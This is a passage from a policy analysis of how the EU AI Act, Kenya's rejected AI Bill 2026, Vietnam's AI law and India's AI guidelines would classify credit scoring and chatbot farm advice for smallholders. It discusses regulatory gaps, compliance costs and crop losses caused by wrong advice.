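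In Kenya, the researchers told owners directly that the advice could be wrong, and the weaker half still lost money. A general caution in Wu's answer might therefore not have saved his sesame, although he believes otherwise, but a specific warning that fomesafen kills sesame almost certainly would have.

Much of the trial does not carry over to smallholder farming. Most participants sold goods or services, and the researchers reported no separate result for the fifth who worked in agriculture. The owners were young, educated and online, while many smallholders cannot comfortably send a text message. A business owner who asks how to win customers gets several options, none of them clearly right, and can use her knowledge of the neighbourhood to choose. Wu got a single plan for a question that had a wrong answer, and only knowledge of herbicides, not better judgment about his own farm, would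 have helped him.

Shopkeepers and farmers also differ in how quickly they can correct a mistake. A shopkeeper who cuts prices can see within days that she is losing money and raise them again, but a farmer who sows on the wrong date may not find out until harvest and has to wait a year to try again. For this reason, bad advice could do more damage on a farm than in a shop.

There are also reasons to expect less harm. A good sowing date or a reminder to weed is right for most farms in a district, so a farmer needs little judgment to benefit. The phone advice to rice farmers in Odisha helped mainly where the weather was bad, the opposite of the Kenyan pattern. The Kenyan assistant also ran on a 2023 model, and a current one might ask the milk seller what he paid his supplier before suggesting a free litre.

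The Farmer.Chat trial in Nakuru could settle part of this question if its researchers report results separately for the farmers who had the lowest harvests and the least money when the trial began.

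## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act lists software that scores a person for a loan as high-risk, but not software that tells a farmer what to spray. It also leaves out most of what happens to a borrower after the score, including fees, crop insurance and debt collection. Some of the Act's criteria fit smallholders well, such as whether people can undo the harm, but the European Commission uses them to decide what to add to the list, not to classify a particular system. The duties for listed uses begin only on 2 December 2027.

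### Whom the Act binds

The Act came into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended text, which distinguishes providers, which develop a system and market it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. The Act binds providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers based in the EU. It also binds firms elsewhere if the system's output is for use in the EU.

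A Kenyan lender that builds its own software and lends only in Kenya therefore has no duties under the Act. A company in Berlin that ran scoring software on Kenyan farmers might have some duties, because it is a deployer based in the EU, but it could probably avoid them by having a Kenyan subsidiary do the scoring.

Outside Europe the list matters mainly as a model. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere and as a way for Europe to lead globally. The Commission is promoting its own work, but a ministry with few specialists still has good reason to start from a finished list. If it copies the European one, it also copies European judgments about which mistakes ruin people. The drafters presumably had in mind people with wages and bank accounts, not families who eat half of what they grow. The next section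 covers Kenya's own list.

### Two routes into the strict tier

Besides the banned, strict and nearly free tiers, the Act has a fourth, which requires openness about some systems, such as chatbots. Firms may still sell high-risk systems, but the provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test and document the system, and make sure people can oversee it. The provider must also consider vulnerable groups and use data that suit the place where the system will be used. These last two duties would help smallholders, but they apply only to high-risk systems.

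An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I to the Act and needs assessment by an outside body before sale. Those laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices and farm vehicles, among other things.

Annex III lists uses, not products, in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Only the few specific uses listed under each area count as high-risk. Point 5(b), under essential services, covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score.

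Whether a system matches a listed use depends on the purpose its provider declares in instructions, advertisements and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement does not affect this match. Having an officer sign off on every decision the software recommends therefore does not take a lender's system out of the high-risk tier.

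General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because their makers advertise them for almost everything. In the draft, the European Commission treats such a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them. This widens the high-risk tier considerably, but only for uses on the list. A chatbot company has to rule out credit scoring to avoid falling under point 5(b), but it does not have to rule out advice on herbicides. A lender that uses an ordinary chatbot to score applicants takes on the provider's duties.

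Some systems match a listed use but do little in it, and Article 6(3) lets their providers opt out of the tier. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
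- It prepares material for an assessment that comes later.

A program that sorts scanned loan applications into folders would probably be exempt from high-risk status. The provider makes this judgment itself, writes down its reasons and registers the system. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), providers have had to supply less information for the register since July 2026.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring does this, so a lender can hardly ever use the exemption for it. A lender also cannot get the exemption by splitting the scoring into several programs, because the European Commission would assess them together if their combined output materially influences the decision.

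### One farm loan, stage by stage

If a lender offered Romanian smallholders the kind of seasonal input loan that Apollo sells in Kenya and used a separate program at each stage, only one of those programs would clearly be high-risk under the draft guidelines.

| What the program does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which farmers get an offer | No | Marketing is outside, if it plays no part in assessing credit |
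| Helps a farmer fill in the application | No | It does not assess her |
| Looks for forged documents | No | Point 5(b) excludes fraud detection |
| Scores the farmer | Yes | Point 5(b) |
| Sets her interest rate | No, if it is a separate system | Pricing is not a listed use |
| Values land or equipment that she pledges | No | It assesses the asset, not the person |
| Predicts which borrowers will default | No, if only for the lender's own risk control | It works after the credit decision |
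| Prices her crop insurance | No | Annex III lists only life and health insurance |
| Chases late payments | No | Debt collection is not a listed use |
| Advises her on fertiliser | No | Farm advice is not a listed use |

A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and the lender may base it on income, payment behaviour or even place of residence. The loan must count as an essential service. Ordinary loans and publicly funded microcredit for people at risk of exclusion count, but loans for holidays do not. A loan for seed would presumably count.

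The Commission lists scoring because a score often decides who gets access to essential services and may discriminate. This can happen to farmers when software looks for regular phone payments and turns away people who are paid at harvest. The concern fits over-indebtedness less well, because a model can correctly predict that a woman will repay on time even if she does so by feeding her children less. The Act requires providers to consider risks to health, and a conscientious provider could count hunger as one, but it would have to look beyond its repayment records to find it.

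The rule on pricing is unclear. A separate program that sets the interest rate is outside the high-risk tier even if it takes the credit score as its input, but a single system that both scores and prices is inside. This seems to reward lenders for splitting their software. Yet the draft also warns that regulators will judge split systems as a whole, without explaining when two linked programs count as separate. The distinction matters for loans like Malawi's Kutchova, whose scoring firm rated customers by "predicted profitability". Point 5(b) would probably cover a European lender that used a score like that to decide who could borrow, but might not cover one that used it only to set late fees.

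Software that monitors borrowers for early signs of distress is outside the high-risk list if the lender uses it only to control its own risk. If the lender also used it to raise a customer's limit, as digital lenders constantly do, it would probably count as credit scoring, because the draft treats the extension of a credit line as an essential service. The monitoring software would also be the lender's program most likely to detect that a household was in trouble, but the Act's classification does not oblige the lender to act on what it finds.

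EU consumer protection and data protection rules apply alongside the Act and cover some of the stages in the table. A country that copied the list without these other laws would give its people much less protection than Europeans have.

### Is a farmer's field business data?

Point 5(b) covers the scoring of natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies. According to the European Commission's draft, sole traders are natural persons even in their business dealings. Most smallholders would be sole traders, so their scores seem to belong in the high-risk tier. However, the draft also concludes that a system scoring the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity is not evaluating a natural person "when it uses only business or company data".

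Farmerline, the lender in the Ghanaian trial, scores farmers on their farm's characteristics, past production and crop sales. A lender in Europe could plausibly call all of that business data and stay out of the high-risk tier. Apollo's software also uses household details and any credit bureau record, so it would probably count as high-risk. M-Shwari's score is based on airtime and mobile money, which a farmer uses both to pay for seed and to send money to her mother, so it would almost certainly count as high-risk too.

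The borrowers in these examples stand to lose much the same things. A family that eats from its field depends on it for both food and income, so a satellite image of its maize plot is also information about what the household will eat next spring, whatever a lender calls it. If the score is wrong and the farmer cannot repay, she is personally liable for the debt.

The example makes more sense for a shop that keeps its accounts separate from its owner's personal finances, which is presumably the case the Commission had in mind. It could also have a good side effect if lenders dropped call records and contact lists to stay out of the high-risk tier. But it would let a lender avoid legal duties by choosing different data, without changing the risk to the borrower.

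The rule on profiling would not close this gap, because it prevents a provider from using the Article 6(3) exemption but does not bring in a system that matches no listed use. Farmers who borrow through a company would also not be covered. The draft excludes the assessment of an owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary, and a lender could argue the same about a cooperative and its members.

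These examples may still change. The guidelines were due in February 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026), but the European Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared by September. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A farmer whose lender relied on the business-data example could therefore ask a court to reject that example.

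### Tractors, but not advice

Annex III does not list farm advice. Extension officers teach farmers, but the uses listed under education and vocational training concern admissions, marking, the level of education a person can reach and cheating in tests, not the quality of teaching. The essential services area comes closer, since point 5(a) covers software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential assistance. A program that decides which farmers get subsidised fertiliser could therefore be high-risk, but a chatbot that tells them how much to spread would not be.

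Annex I does apply to some farm equipment, because it includes the EU's law on agricultural and forestry vehicles. An AI system counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A camera that stops a tractor when a child walks in front of it would qualify. Software that only adjusts the seed rate to raise yields normally would not, since the July 2026 amendments exclude systems used solely for performance, convenience or other purposes unrelated to safety. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition risked putting more systems in the high-risk tier than their risks justified.

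For tractors and other farm vehicles, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the vehicle law, but most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. The July amendments moved machinery, which would include many farm robots, to the same arrangement.

Annex I also covers the safety of unmanned aircraft, so in Europe software that kept a spraying drone from hitting a bystander could be a high-risk safety component. The software that chose the herbicide for Mr Wu's sesame field would not be one, although the herbicide killed the crop.

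The Act does have one rule for a farm chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. This would not have helped Mr Wu, who already knew the app was an AI system and had used it for more than a year for that reason.

The user's circumstances matter more under one of the Act's bans than under Annex III. The ban covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if they materially distort her behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A lender might break this rule if its software targeted families in a lean month and pushed them into loans they could not repay. But a single $5 loan would hardly count as significant harm, and a chatbot that recommends the wrong spray by mistake does not exploit anyone's vulnerability.

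### The Commission's first review

The European Commission has to check once a year whether the list needs changing. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out in May and proposed no additions to Annex III. Member states mostly thought it too early to change a list that was not yet in force.

The Commission also held a public consultation in the summer of 2025 and received 547 responses. Companies sent 150, business and other associations 93, civil society groups 56 and consumer organisations five. About 20% of respondents wanted to add uses or areas to the list or widen existing uses. The Commission reports that a substantial number considered the list adequate, but that number includes everyone who left the question blank.

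Several respondents pointed out that Annex III covers only life and health insurance, and named motor, home, professional liability and disability cover as missing. The review does not mention crop insurance. The Commission promised to monitor the area. Some respondents also wanted debt collection on the list. The Commission accepted that it might fit under essential services or justice, and promised to monitor how widely firms use such systems and what harm they do, especially to vulnerable consumers. The review does not discuss harassment by loan apps in Kenya, Nigeria and India, which would be relevant evidence, although most of it was done by people using phones rather than by automated systems.

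Farming comes up only in a footnote, where the Commission lists "certain AI systems used in livestock farming" among the suggestions it rejected because their risk was not equivalent to that of the uses already on the list. It does not identify the systems or explain how it reached this judgment. The judgment may well be right for a European dairy with 200 cows and a vet on call, but it would be harder to defend for a household whose savings consist of two cows.

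The closest parallel to farm advice in the review is the self-help chatbot, which offers emotional support without being a medical device. One member state and several respondents asked whether such chatbots should be high-risk. The Commission found that most of them match no listed use and that their duty to disclose that they are AI might reduce some of the risk. It decided to collect more evidence. Given this approach to chatbots that advise people in mental distress, the Commission is unlikely to act faster on ones that advise farmers.

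The Commission also searched for evidence of actual harm. It sorted 3,791 incidents that the OECD's AI incident monitor had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025 by the part of the Act that might apply. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 10% concerned products under Annex I, and some others concerned transparency or were hypothetical. Around 30% deserved a closer look, and a third of those, roughly 380 incidents, seemed to belong to one of the eight areas.

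The monitor collects incidents automatically, mostly from the media, and the Commission warns that its entries are incomplete and often too short to classify. For smallholders, missing incidents matter more than errors like the one about Mr Wu's field, because the media will rarely report that a family lost half an acre of maize to bad advice.

The sorting also made the review unlikely to find a missing area, because the Commission closely examined only incidents that might fall under a ban or one of the eight existing areas. A crop lost to a chatbot's advice would fit neither, so such cases would have been excluded at the first step, however many the monitor held. The Commission was not looking for new areas, since the Act schedules that work for later, but the absence of farm advice from its findings is not evidence that the harm is rare.

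### How a use could join the list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission could add debt collection this way if the evidence were strong enough. It could probably add crop insurance too, as an essential private service.

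The Commission could in theory treat public farm advice as an essential service that a bad chatbot prevents people from enjoying, because the essential services area covers "enjoyment" of services as well as access to them. That seems a stretch, particularly for a commercial app. Otherwise, farm advice would need a new area, which only the Parliament and Council can add. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to change the areas. The Parliament and Council passed the Digital Omnibus in under eight months, but the original Act took about three years. If the Commission proposed a farming area in August 2028, the area would exist by about spring 2029 at the Omnibus's pace and by 2031 at the original Act's.

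To judge whether a new use is risky enough, the Commission must consider the criteria in Article 7(2). Three of them describe the smallholder's position closely:

- *Dependence*: how far people depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out of it.
- *Vulnerability*: whether there is an imbalance of power, or people are vulnerable in relation to the deployer because of their knowledge, their economic or social circumstances, or their age.
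- *Reversibility*: how easily someone can correct or undo the outcome.

The last two criteria would count against farm advice. A farmer asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar pest because she knows too little about it. If following the answer kills her crop in July, she cannot sow again until the next season. Dependence is more debatable, because she is free to ignore the reply. But Kenya has so few extension officers that, without the chatbot, many farmers would have at most a neighbour to ask.

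Other criteria in Article 7(2) can weigh against listing a system as high-risk. The Commission must consider the system's benefits, and phone advice did protect rice farmers in Odisha when the weather was bad. It must also consider how far existing law prevents the harm or offers redress. Another criterion, a system's ability to affect many people at once, would support listing a chatbot that gives a whole district the same wrong answer.

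The Commission would apply these criteria to the EU, where most farmers can probably still reach an adviser, so it could reasonably leave farm chatbots off its list. A Kenyan ministry applying the same criteria to Kenyan farms could reasonably include them. A country looking for a model may therefore find the criteria more useful than the list.

The criteria in Article 7(2) do not classify individual systems. A regulator cannot use them to classify one chatbot as high-risk because its users are poor, or to exempt a scoring system because its customers are rich. A credit-scoring system has the same classification whether it scores salaried customers in Munich or shepherds in Sardinia, and a chatbot has the same classification whether it advises hobby gardeners or families who live off their plots. A later section covers proposals to make the setting part of the classification.

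### The case for a closed list

The main argument for a closed list is certainty, since a provider can check in advance whether its system's purpose is listed but cannot know how much savings its future users will have. The list is also the same in all 27 member states, which matters to a firm that sells across borders.

The other argument is about proportionality. The European Commission stresses that only a limited set of uses within the eight areas is high-risk, so most systems in those areas avoid the heavy duties. Such duties can force a low-cost service to close. If compliance cost a non-profit $200,000, that would be 20 cents per farmer for a million farmers, but more than $13 per farmer for 15,000, about as many as Farmer.Chat had in its first year. The advice itself might cost $1 to provide. If the service closed, its users might turn to a general chatbot with no vetted documents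 behind it.

These are good arguments for having a list, but they do not show that the current entries are the right ones. An entry for AI systems that recommend a pesticide or its dose would be about as easy to check as the one for credit scoring. It would cover the advice most likely to destroy a crop or poison someone, without covering reminders to weed.

Under the Commission's draft reading, a general-purpose chatbot is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the listed uses. If pesticide advice were added to the list, every large chatbot company would have to accept the duties for it or stop its chatbot from giving any, and many would presumably choose to stop. Farmers with an adviser or a good farm chatbot within reach would then be safer, but the rest would lose a source that is usually better than nothing.

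### A start in December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for products under Annex I to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards that tell firms in detail how to comply were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In October 2026 they published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in preparation. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

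A high-risk system already on the market by the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, unless public authorities use it, in which case the deadline is August 2030. A lender could therefore launch a scoring system in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules for years. It would soon need to update the system, because scoring models become less accurate as customers change, but updating a model with new data may not count as a significant design change. For banks, the draft guidelines refer to existing banking rules on which model changes are material, but other lenders have no such reference point.

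Until then, no European authority can enforce the high-risk duties against a lender, so a country that copied the list today would be adopting rules before anyone knows how well they work.

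## Kenya's sector list, and the approaches of Vietnam and India

Kenya's draft AI law had a far wider high-risk tier than Europe's. The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 covered agriculture and finance as whole sectors, so it could have put a loan app, a pest chatbot and a service that texts farmers the weather forecast under the same duties. A Senate committee rejected the bill in October 2026, and Kenya still has no AI law. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that leaves the high-risk list to the Prime Minister. India has published guidelines without a list and relies on existing regulators. Kenya and India both have rules for digital lenders, so in those countries the design of AI rules matters most for farm advice, which hardly anyone regulates.

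### Seven sectors in one tier

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored the bill, which came out on 19 February 2026. On 6 February, according to iAfrica, the High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition. The petitioners argued that Kenya's lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality.

The bill would have created an independent AI Commissioner and four risk tiers: unacceptable (banned), high, limited and minimal. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes the high-risk tier as systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The EU also starts from broad areas, but then names particular uses within them, such as credit scoring. Kenya's bill names only the sectors, so its high-risk tier could cover a flower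 exporter's invoice-sorting program or a bank's spam filter.

Lawyers call this fault over-inclusion, meaning that a category covers many things that do not pose the danger it is meant to control. The law firm Bowmans warned that the list could cover a very wide range of routine applications and burden them disproportionately.

The text also supports a narrower reading. Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a law firm's commentary, reprints the clauses. Clause 2 counts a system as high-risk only if it could seriously endanger people's health, safety or basic rights, or the welfare of society, and leaves the details to regulations. Clause 25 first requires the Commissioner to classify systems by their level of risk, then mentions the sectors. A regulator could treat any system in a listed sector as high-risk, which would include the spam filter, or could treat the list as a guide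 to where serious risks are likely.

Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, calls the seven sectors the right ones for Kenya. But Latif also concludes that a scoring system that refuses someone a mobile loan might or might not count as high-risk, depending on regulations that did not yet exist.

Under clause 25, the Commissioner classifies systems, but the minister for information and communications (the Cabinet Secretary) writes the categories into regulations on the Commissioner's recommendation. The Commissioner must also update the criteria periodically by the same route. Kenya could therefore have moved weather services into a lower tier without going back to Parliament, which is an advantage over a list fixed in statute. But the bill set no deadline for the regulations and gave providers no procedure for requesting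 a lower tier.

### Three services, one set of duties

On the broad reading, the provider or deployer of any system in the seven sectors would have had to assess its risks and its effect on human rights before launch. It would have had to reduce the risks it found, provide human oversight and make the system's decisions explainable. It would also have had to keep records of the input data, training data, outputs and performance for at least five years. Providers would have filed an annual compliance report, and the Commissioner would have listed each system on a public register.

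These duties make little sense for a small weather service. Suppose a charity runs a program that predicts the start of the rains and texts the date to farmers. The bill's definition of AI includes systems that infer predictions, so the program would probably count as AI. A farmer who sows too early because of a wrong date can lose her seed. But the charity could address that risk by checking its past forecasts against rainfall and telling farmers how often it had been wrong, and a human rights impact assessment would add little to that.

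If the paperwork cost a million shillings (about $7,700, an illustrative figure), the same money would pay for roughly 385,000 messages at the two US cents each that the Kenyan sugarcane programme paid. A million shillings is under 0.2% of what the average licensed digital lender in Kenya has lent.

A pest chatbot does need a risk assessment, because a wrong dose can kill a crop or poison someone. An assessor could require a dose check like the one in KrishokTech, the Bengali chatbot. Other duties would be hard or impossible to meet. A Kenyan non-profit could not keep records of training data, because most farm chatbots run on a language model from a foreign company that does not share that data. Latif points out that the bill puts duties on whoever deploys a system in Kenya but none on the foreign company that built the underlying model.

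Keeping the inputs would be possible but uncomfortable. Farmer.Chat's Kenyan users asked roughly 225,500 questions in about its first year. At that rate, the service would hold more than 1.1 million questions after five years, some with photographs or recorded speech. The bill also required clear labels on AI-generated voices, so phone lines that read answers aloud would have needed a spoken label, which seems reasonable and cheap.

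The duties suit loan apps best, because the lender usually trains its own scoring model, so it has the data, and it can afford a compliance officer. An explanation would help a refused applicant, and a separate clause required human oversight of critical decisions, with a qualified person able to override the software. If the regulations had counted a seasonal farm loan as critical, the woman in Ugenya whom Apollo refused over a 500-shilling default could have asked someone to consider her two cows, three goats and acre of land.

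The bill would have done less about the harms that Kenyan borrowers report most. Even if a scoring model is accurate and explainable, the loan can still fall due four months before the harvest. An assessor might have counted over-indebtedness as a risk to societal welfare, but the bill did not define "societal welfare". The duty to keep input data for five years could also have harmed borrowers, since some lenders had already misused the phone data they held.

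### Who counts as a deployer?

Sector lists have a deeper problem with general-purpose chatbots. Mr Wu's app was not a farming product, but he used it to farm. If use in agriculture were enough to make a system high-risk, every general chatbot in Kenya would have been high-risk as soon as one farmer asked it about maize. If only systems built for agriculture counted, the heavy duties would fall on a farming chatbot with vetted manuals but not on an unvetted general one. Farmers might then be left with only the riskier service.

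The bill's definitions made this worse. A deployer was anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except end-users acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A farmer who asks a chatbot about armyworm in a crop she intends to sell is arguably acting professionally, so the bill, read literally, could have required her to carry out a human rights impact assessment first. The drafters had not ruled this out, although no sensible regulator would enforce it and a court would probably call her a user instead.

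A similar slip affected the right to challenge automated decisions. Clause 28 required the "user" of a system to provide human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The drafters evidently meant the lender, but the bill defined a user as anyone who interacts with an AI system or is affected by one, which includes the borrower whom the software turned down.

The sector list does have some advantages. Under the EU's draft guidelines, a lender can keep a pricing program out of the high-risk tier by keeping it separate, and software that chases late payments is also outside that tier. In Kenya, both would have counted as systems used in finance, so splitting the software would not have helped the lender. The list would also have covered crop insurance and pesticide advice, which the EU's list leaves out, and a small firm could at least have seen easily that it might be affected.

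### Penalties without compensation

Anyone who deployed a high-risk system without the risk assessment, or without measures to reduce the risks, would have faced a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $38,000), up to two years in prison, or both. Failing to disclose how a system works, or obstructing the Commissioner, would have carried a fine of up to 1 million shillings or up to six months in prison. These maximum penalties would have been the same for the weather charity and the largest lender. Directors and officers who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also have been guilty.

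A mistake in the penalty clause might have made it unenforceable. Clause 35 created the offences but set punishments for offences "under section 34", which deals with public bodies and creates no offences. A court might have read this as an obvious slip, though courts tend to interpret criminal provisions strictly. Parliament would presumably have corrected it before passing the bill.

Another offence covered breaches of the Commissioner's ethical guidelines that led to bias, discrimination or harm to individuals. Oraro describes those guidelines as non-binding, but developers would have had strong reason to follow them, because ignoring them risked six months in prison. The makers of a farm chatbot might have faced prosecution if such a breach caused it to give a harmful answer.

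The bill gave injured people no right to compensation. Latif makes this criticism about discriminatory credit decisions, but it applies equally to crop losses. A Kenyan farmer in Mr Wu's position could have complained to the Commissioner, who could have investigated and fined the provider, but the fine would not have paid for her seed. Latif contrasts the bill with a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025.

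### The committee's rejection

The Senate gave the bill its first reading on 2 April 2026, and its committee on information and communications technology had until 2 May to report. The committee took public comments until 5 May, three days after that deadline (Ngugi, 2026, *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*). In August the parliamentary tracker Mzalendo still showed no vote.

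Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee had rejected the bill by 16 October. The committee considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, and feared that together they would drive local developers out of the market. Ngugi finds the worry reasonable, because much of Kenyan AI consists of startups with thin margins that adapt open-source tools for farming, health, lending and education. All four fields are on the high-risk list.

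The committee's case against the duties is stronger than its case against the penalties. Kenya's Data Protection Act already allows fines of up to 5 million shillings, and up to ten years in prison for some offences, yet technology firms operate there. The duties would have cost money even for firms that never broke a rule, and the sector list greatly increased that cost by extending the duties to nearly every useful application. A shorter list might have met most of the committee's objections, but the committee did not choose one.

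*Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national AI policy. This fits Kenya's existing AI strategy, which envisages gradual regulation, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The recommendation does not bind the full Senate, but a bill rarely survives when the responsible committee wants to drop it.

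### What Kenyan law still covers

Borrowers keep some protection under section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act. A person can object to a decision that software makes alone if it significantly affects her, with exceptions such as when she consented or the decision is necessary for a contract. Even when an exception applies, the firm must tell her in writing that software made the decision, and she can ask it to reconsider or to decide again with a person involved. A farmer who is refused a loan could use this right today if she knew about it. A lender could try to get around section 35 by having an employee approve each refusal without looking at the case.

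The central bank's 2022 rules still govern how digital lenders disclose prices and collect debts, but Latif notes that they don't govern how the lenders' software makes decisions.

Farmers who take advice from a chatbot have much less legal protection. Data protection law limits what the provider may do with a farmer's phone number, photographs and questions, but it does not cover whether the advice is right, and a recommendation to spray is not a decision about the farmer. The bill's failure therefore mainly affects farm advice, where the bill would have added the first duties aimed at this kind of system.

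### Vietnam leaves the list to the Prime Minister

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into three risk tiers. High-risk systems are those that can cause significant harm to life, health, lawful rights, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems are those that can mislead or manipulate users who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk.

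In Vietnam, providers classify their own AI systems before launch, based on the effect on rights and safety, the field of use, who the users are and how many people the system reaches. They must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any system they classify as medium- or high-risk. High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the legal requirements. The Prime Minister issues the list of high-risk systems and decides which of them need a certificate from an outside body.

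The statute does not name credit scoring or farm advice as high-risk, so a Vietnamese lender has to check the Prime Minister's list. The transition rules suggest that lawmakers considered finance sensitive, since they give systems already in use in finance, health and education 18 months to comply, until September 2027, and most others 12. The rules do not mention agriculture. A pest chatbot that farmers could mistake for a human adviser, for instance on a phone line, might well be medium-risk even if it is not on the list. Weather texts would probably be low-risk.

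The criteria can take some account of the smallholder's position because they cover the users as well as the field. A service for a million farmers could fall in a higher tier than the same service for a hundred. But the provider classifies its own service and has a commercial reason to choose the lower tier. The law also forbids using AI to exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, including ethnic minorities. This ban could matter in the highlands, where many of the poorest farmers belong to minorities, but like the EU's ban, it would not cover an honest mistake in pesticide advice.

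A list that the Prime Minister can change is quicker to correct than a statute, but it is also easier to change under pressure from a large bank or a ministry. A developer who builds a service this year cannot be sure which tier it will be in next year. Vietnam's law promises small firms free templates and help with assessment costs, which should matter more to a farm startup than to a bank.

### India relies on the regulators it has

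India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws cover many of the risks. They propose voluntary commitments by firms, a national database of AI incidents and a risk assessment framework based on evidence of harm in India, but they set no risk tiers and impose no duties of their own. A central group would coordinate the ministries and regulators, each of which would handle AI in its own field.

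This works reasonably well for lending. The Reserve Bank licenses and inspects lenders and has detailed rules on loan apps. Lenders must record an applicant's age, occupation and income before lending. Their records therefore at least show that an applicant farms, although the rules do not require repayments to wait for the harvest. In August 2025 a Reserve Bank committee also recommended that lenders adopt AI policies approved by their boards. The approach remains weak against lenders that operate without the Reserve Bank's permission, as it was in the harassment cases.

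Farm advice has no such regulator. The constitution makes agriculture a matter for the states, whose departments run the extension services. Under the Insecticides Act of 1968, a national committee registers each pesticide and the states license sellers, so an app that only recommends pesticides needs no licence. A farmer who follows a bad recommendation might turn to the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, but it excludes free services, and most farm chatbots are free. India's data protection act, unlike Kenya's, gives farmers no right to challenge an automated decision.

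An incident database that relies on the media, as the OECD's monitor does, would probably reveal only a little of this harm. It would reveal more if extension officers and the government's farm helplines reported crops that farmers lost after following a chatbot's advice.

### Comparing the three

| | Kenya's bill (rejected in committee) | Vietnam's law | India's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is high-risk | Commissioner and minister, within listed sectors | Provider, using the Prime Minister's list and legal criteria | No high-risk category |
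| Loan app | Probably high-risk | Depends on the list | Reserve Bank's lending rules |
| Pest chatbot | Probably high-risk | Depends on the list, perhaps medium-risk | No specific duty |
| Weather texts | Possibly high-risk | Probably low-risk | No specific duty |
| Cost to a small developer | Two assessments, five years of records, annual reports | Classification, plus an assessment if high-risk | Low, unless a regulator sets rules |
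| Main work for the regulator | Reports and audits from seven sectors | Checking firms' own classifications | Existing supervision of lenders |

India's approach costs a small farm service the least but also protects farmers the least. That may be a good trade-off for weather texts, but it is a worse one for pesticide doses, where a few inexpensive checks could prevent the worst errors. Vietnam could require such checks for pesticide advice alone by adding it to its list. Kenya's bill would have required them too, but only as part of a package burdensome enough to close some of the services it was meant to improve.

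A sector list spares a regulator with few staff from studying what each system does, but it then has to read reports from everyone in the sector. If 1,000 providers each sent one report a year and an official spent two days on each, reading them would take about nine full-time staff, not counting visits to lenders or tests of chatbots. Kenya's central bank, an established regulator, licensed only 281 digital lenders in the four and a half years after its rules came in. Latif considers the bill's funding, from parliamentary allocations and donations, entirely inadequate for the tasks the bill set. The Commissioner would probably have read few of the reports, and a dangerous chatbot could have gone unnoticed among the weather services on the public register.

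Vietnam's system needs fewer officials at the start because firms classify themselves, but someone still has to find the firms that chose too low a tier. India's approach needs hardly any new staff for lending, and it needs none for farm advice only because nobody is responsible for overseeing that advice.

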